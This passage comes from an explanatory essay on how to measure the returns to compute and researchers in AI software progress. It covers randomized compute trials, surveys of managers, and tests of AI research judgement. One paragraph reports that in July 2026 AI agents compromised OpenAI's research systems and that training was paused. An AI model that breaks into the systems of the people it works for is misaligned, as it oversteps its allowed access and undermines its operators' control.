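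Better records would still show only what laboratories chose to do, so Ho and Whitfill call for experiments in their 2025 article. Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much software progress each team makes. Random assignment removes the problem that companies spend more when ideas look promising, which could bias estimates from even the detailed Stockfish record.

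If some teams get four times as much compute as others and improve their software 1.5 times as fast, the rate of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power ln 1.5 / ln 4, or about 0.29. Varying the number of researchers as well would give the corresponding power for labour and show how easily compute and labour can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine with data from laboratories.

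Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3, and that equally funded teams typically differ in speed by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction because of luck and talent. An experimenter would need about 46 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a fourfold difference in compute. With three researchers per team working for three months, that is almost 35 years of expert labour, plus the cost of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also consider such trials expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of people. Agents are cheaper, and their returns are what forecasters want to know. But today's agents may depend on compute in a different way from the systems that would eventually run a laboratory.

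A substitute that would cost almost nothing is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers 1.2, 1.4 and 1.68 times as fast. The last answer is the product of the other two, which fits the Cobb-Douglas formula. Together, the answers imply a λ of log₂ 1.68, or 0.75, with about two thirds of the weight on compute. If the manager had instead said that doubling both would double the pace, that would exceed the product of the separate gains and would suggest that neither input easily replaces the other. However, the answers would be opinions about situations that few managers have experienced.

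OpenAI recently came close to running an accidental experiment. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems, it shut down part of its training infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A security failure is unlikely to depend on how promising the current research ideas are, so it could serve as the kind of instrument that Erdil and colleagues could not find for Stockfish. In August, further restrictions cut the computing power for its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. But OpenAI moved most of the freed chips to other models, and its figures imply that the total for the training work it analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI has not published a matching record of software progress, so nobody can estimate the effect of either interruption.

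None of these designs measures β well. A trial of a few months shows how progress responds to effort at one level of efficiency, while β describes how progress changes as efficiency rises. Experimenters could start some teams with training code from 2020 and others with code from 2026, and compare how quickly each group improves its code. But the teams with the old code would already know many of the later inventions. AI agents would have the same advantage unless their training data stopped in 2020, and agents trained only on data that old might not be capable enough for the test.

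Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments to separate the efficiency gains that come from better data from those that come from better methods. They say that a large role for data could make an explosion less likely. The small-model experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* have since begun to do this. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far researchers can progress without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and the two model sizes that Sanderson and colleagues compared, cover only the low end of the range of training scales. If each run in a series uses ten times as much compute as the last, the largest run uses about 90 per cent of the total. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only organisations able to afford a frontier training run could extend such a series to frontier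 scale, and that experiments would not remove errors in the model used to interpret them.

### Testing research judgement

Researchers can also test how well AI systems choose what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers went off course, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which was also shown how the work turned out, judged the best model's proposal better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

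The 64 per cent figure therefore depends on picking out people's mistakes. A test of complete research projects would avoid this. Experimenters could give AI systems and human experts the same problems and compare how much experimental compute each needs to reach an equally good result.

The result would help show whether limited compute could stop an explosion. Suppose an AI system needed only half as much compute as the experts. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, switching to this system would raise a laboratory's effective research input about 1.6-fold on the same chips. Further gains of this kind with each new model would support Davidson's argument that automated researchers could partly make up for a fixed supply of hardware by choosing better experiments.

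But a laboratory's hardest choices concern experiments that are far too expensive to include in a test like this. The test also could not give r by itself, because it would measure the quality of a research input rather than how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If someone showed that models with better scores also speed up real research, the test could help fill the largest gap in Cunningham and colleagues' equation, which is how research effort responds to capability.
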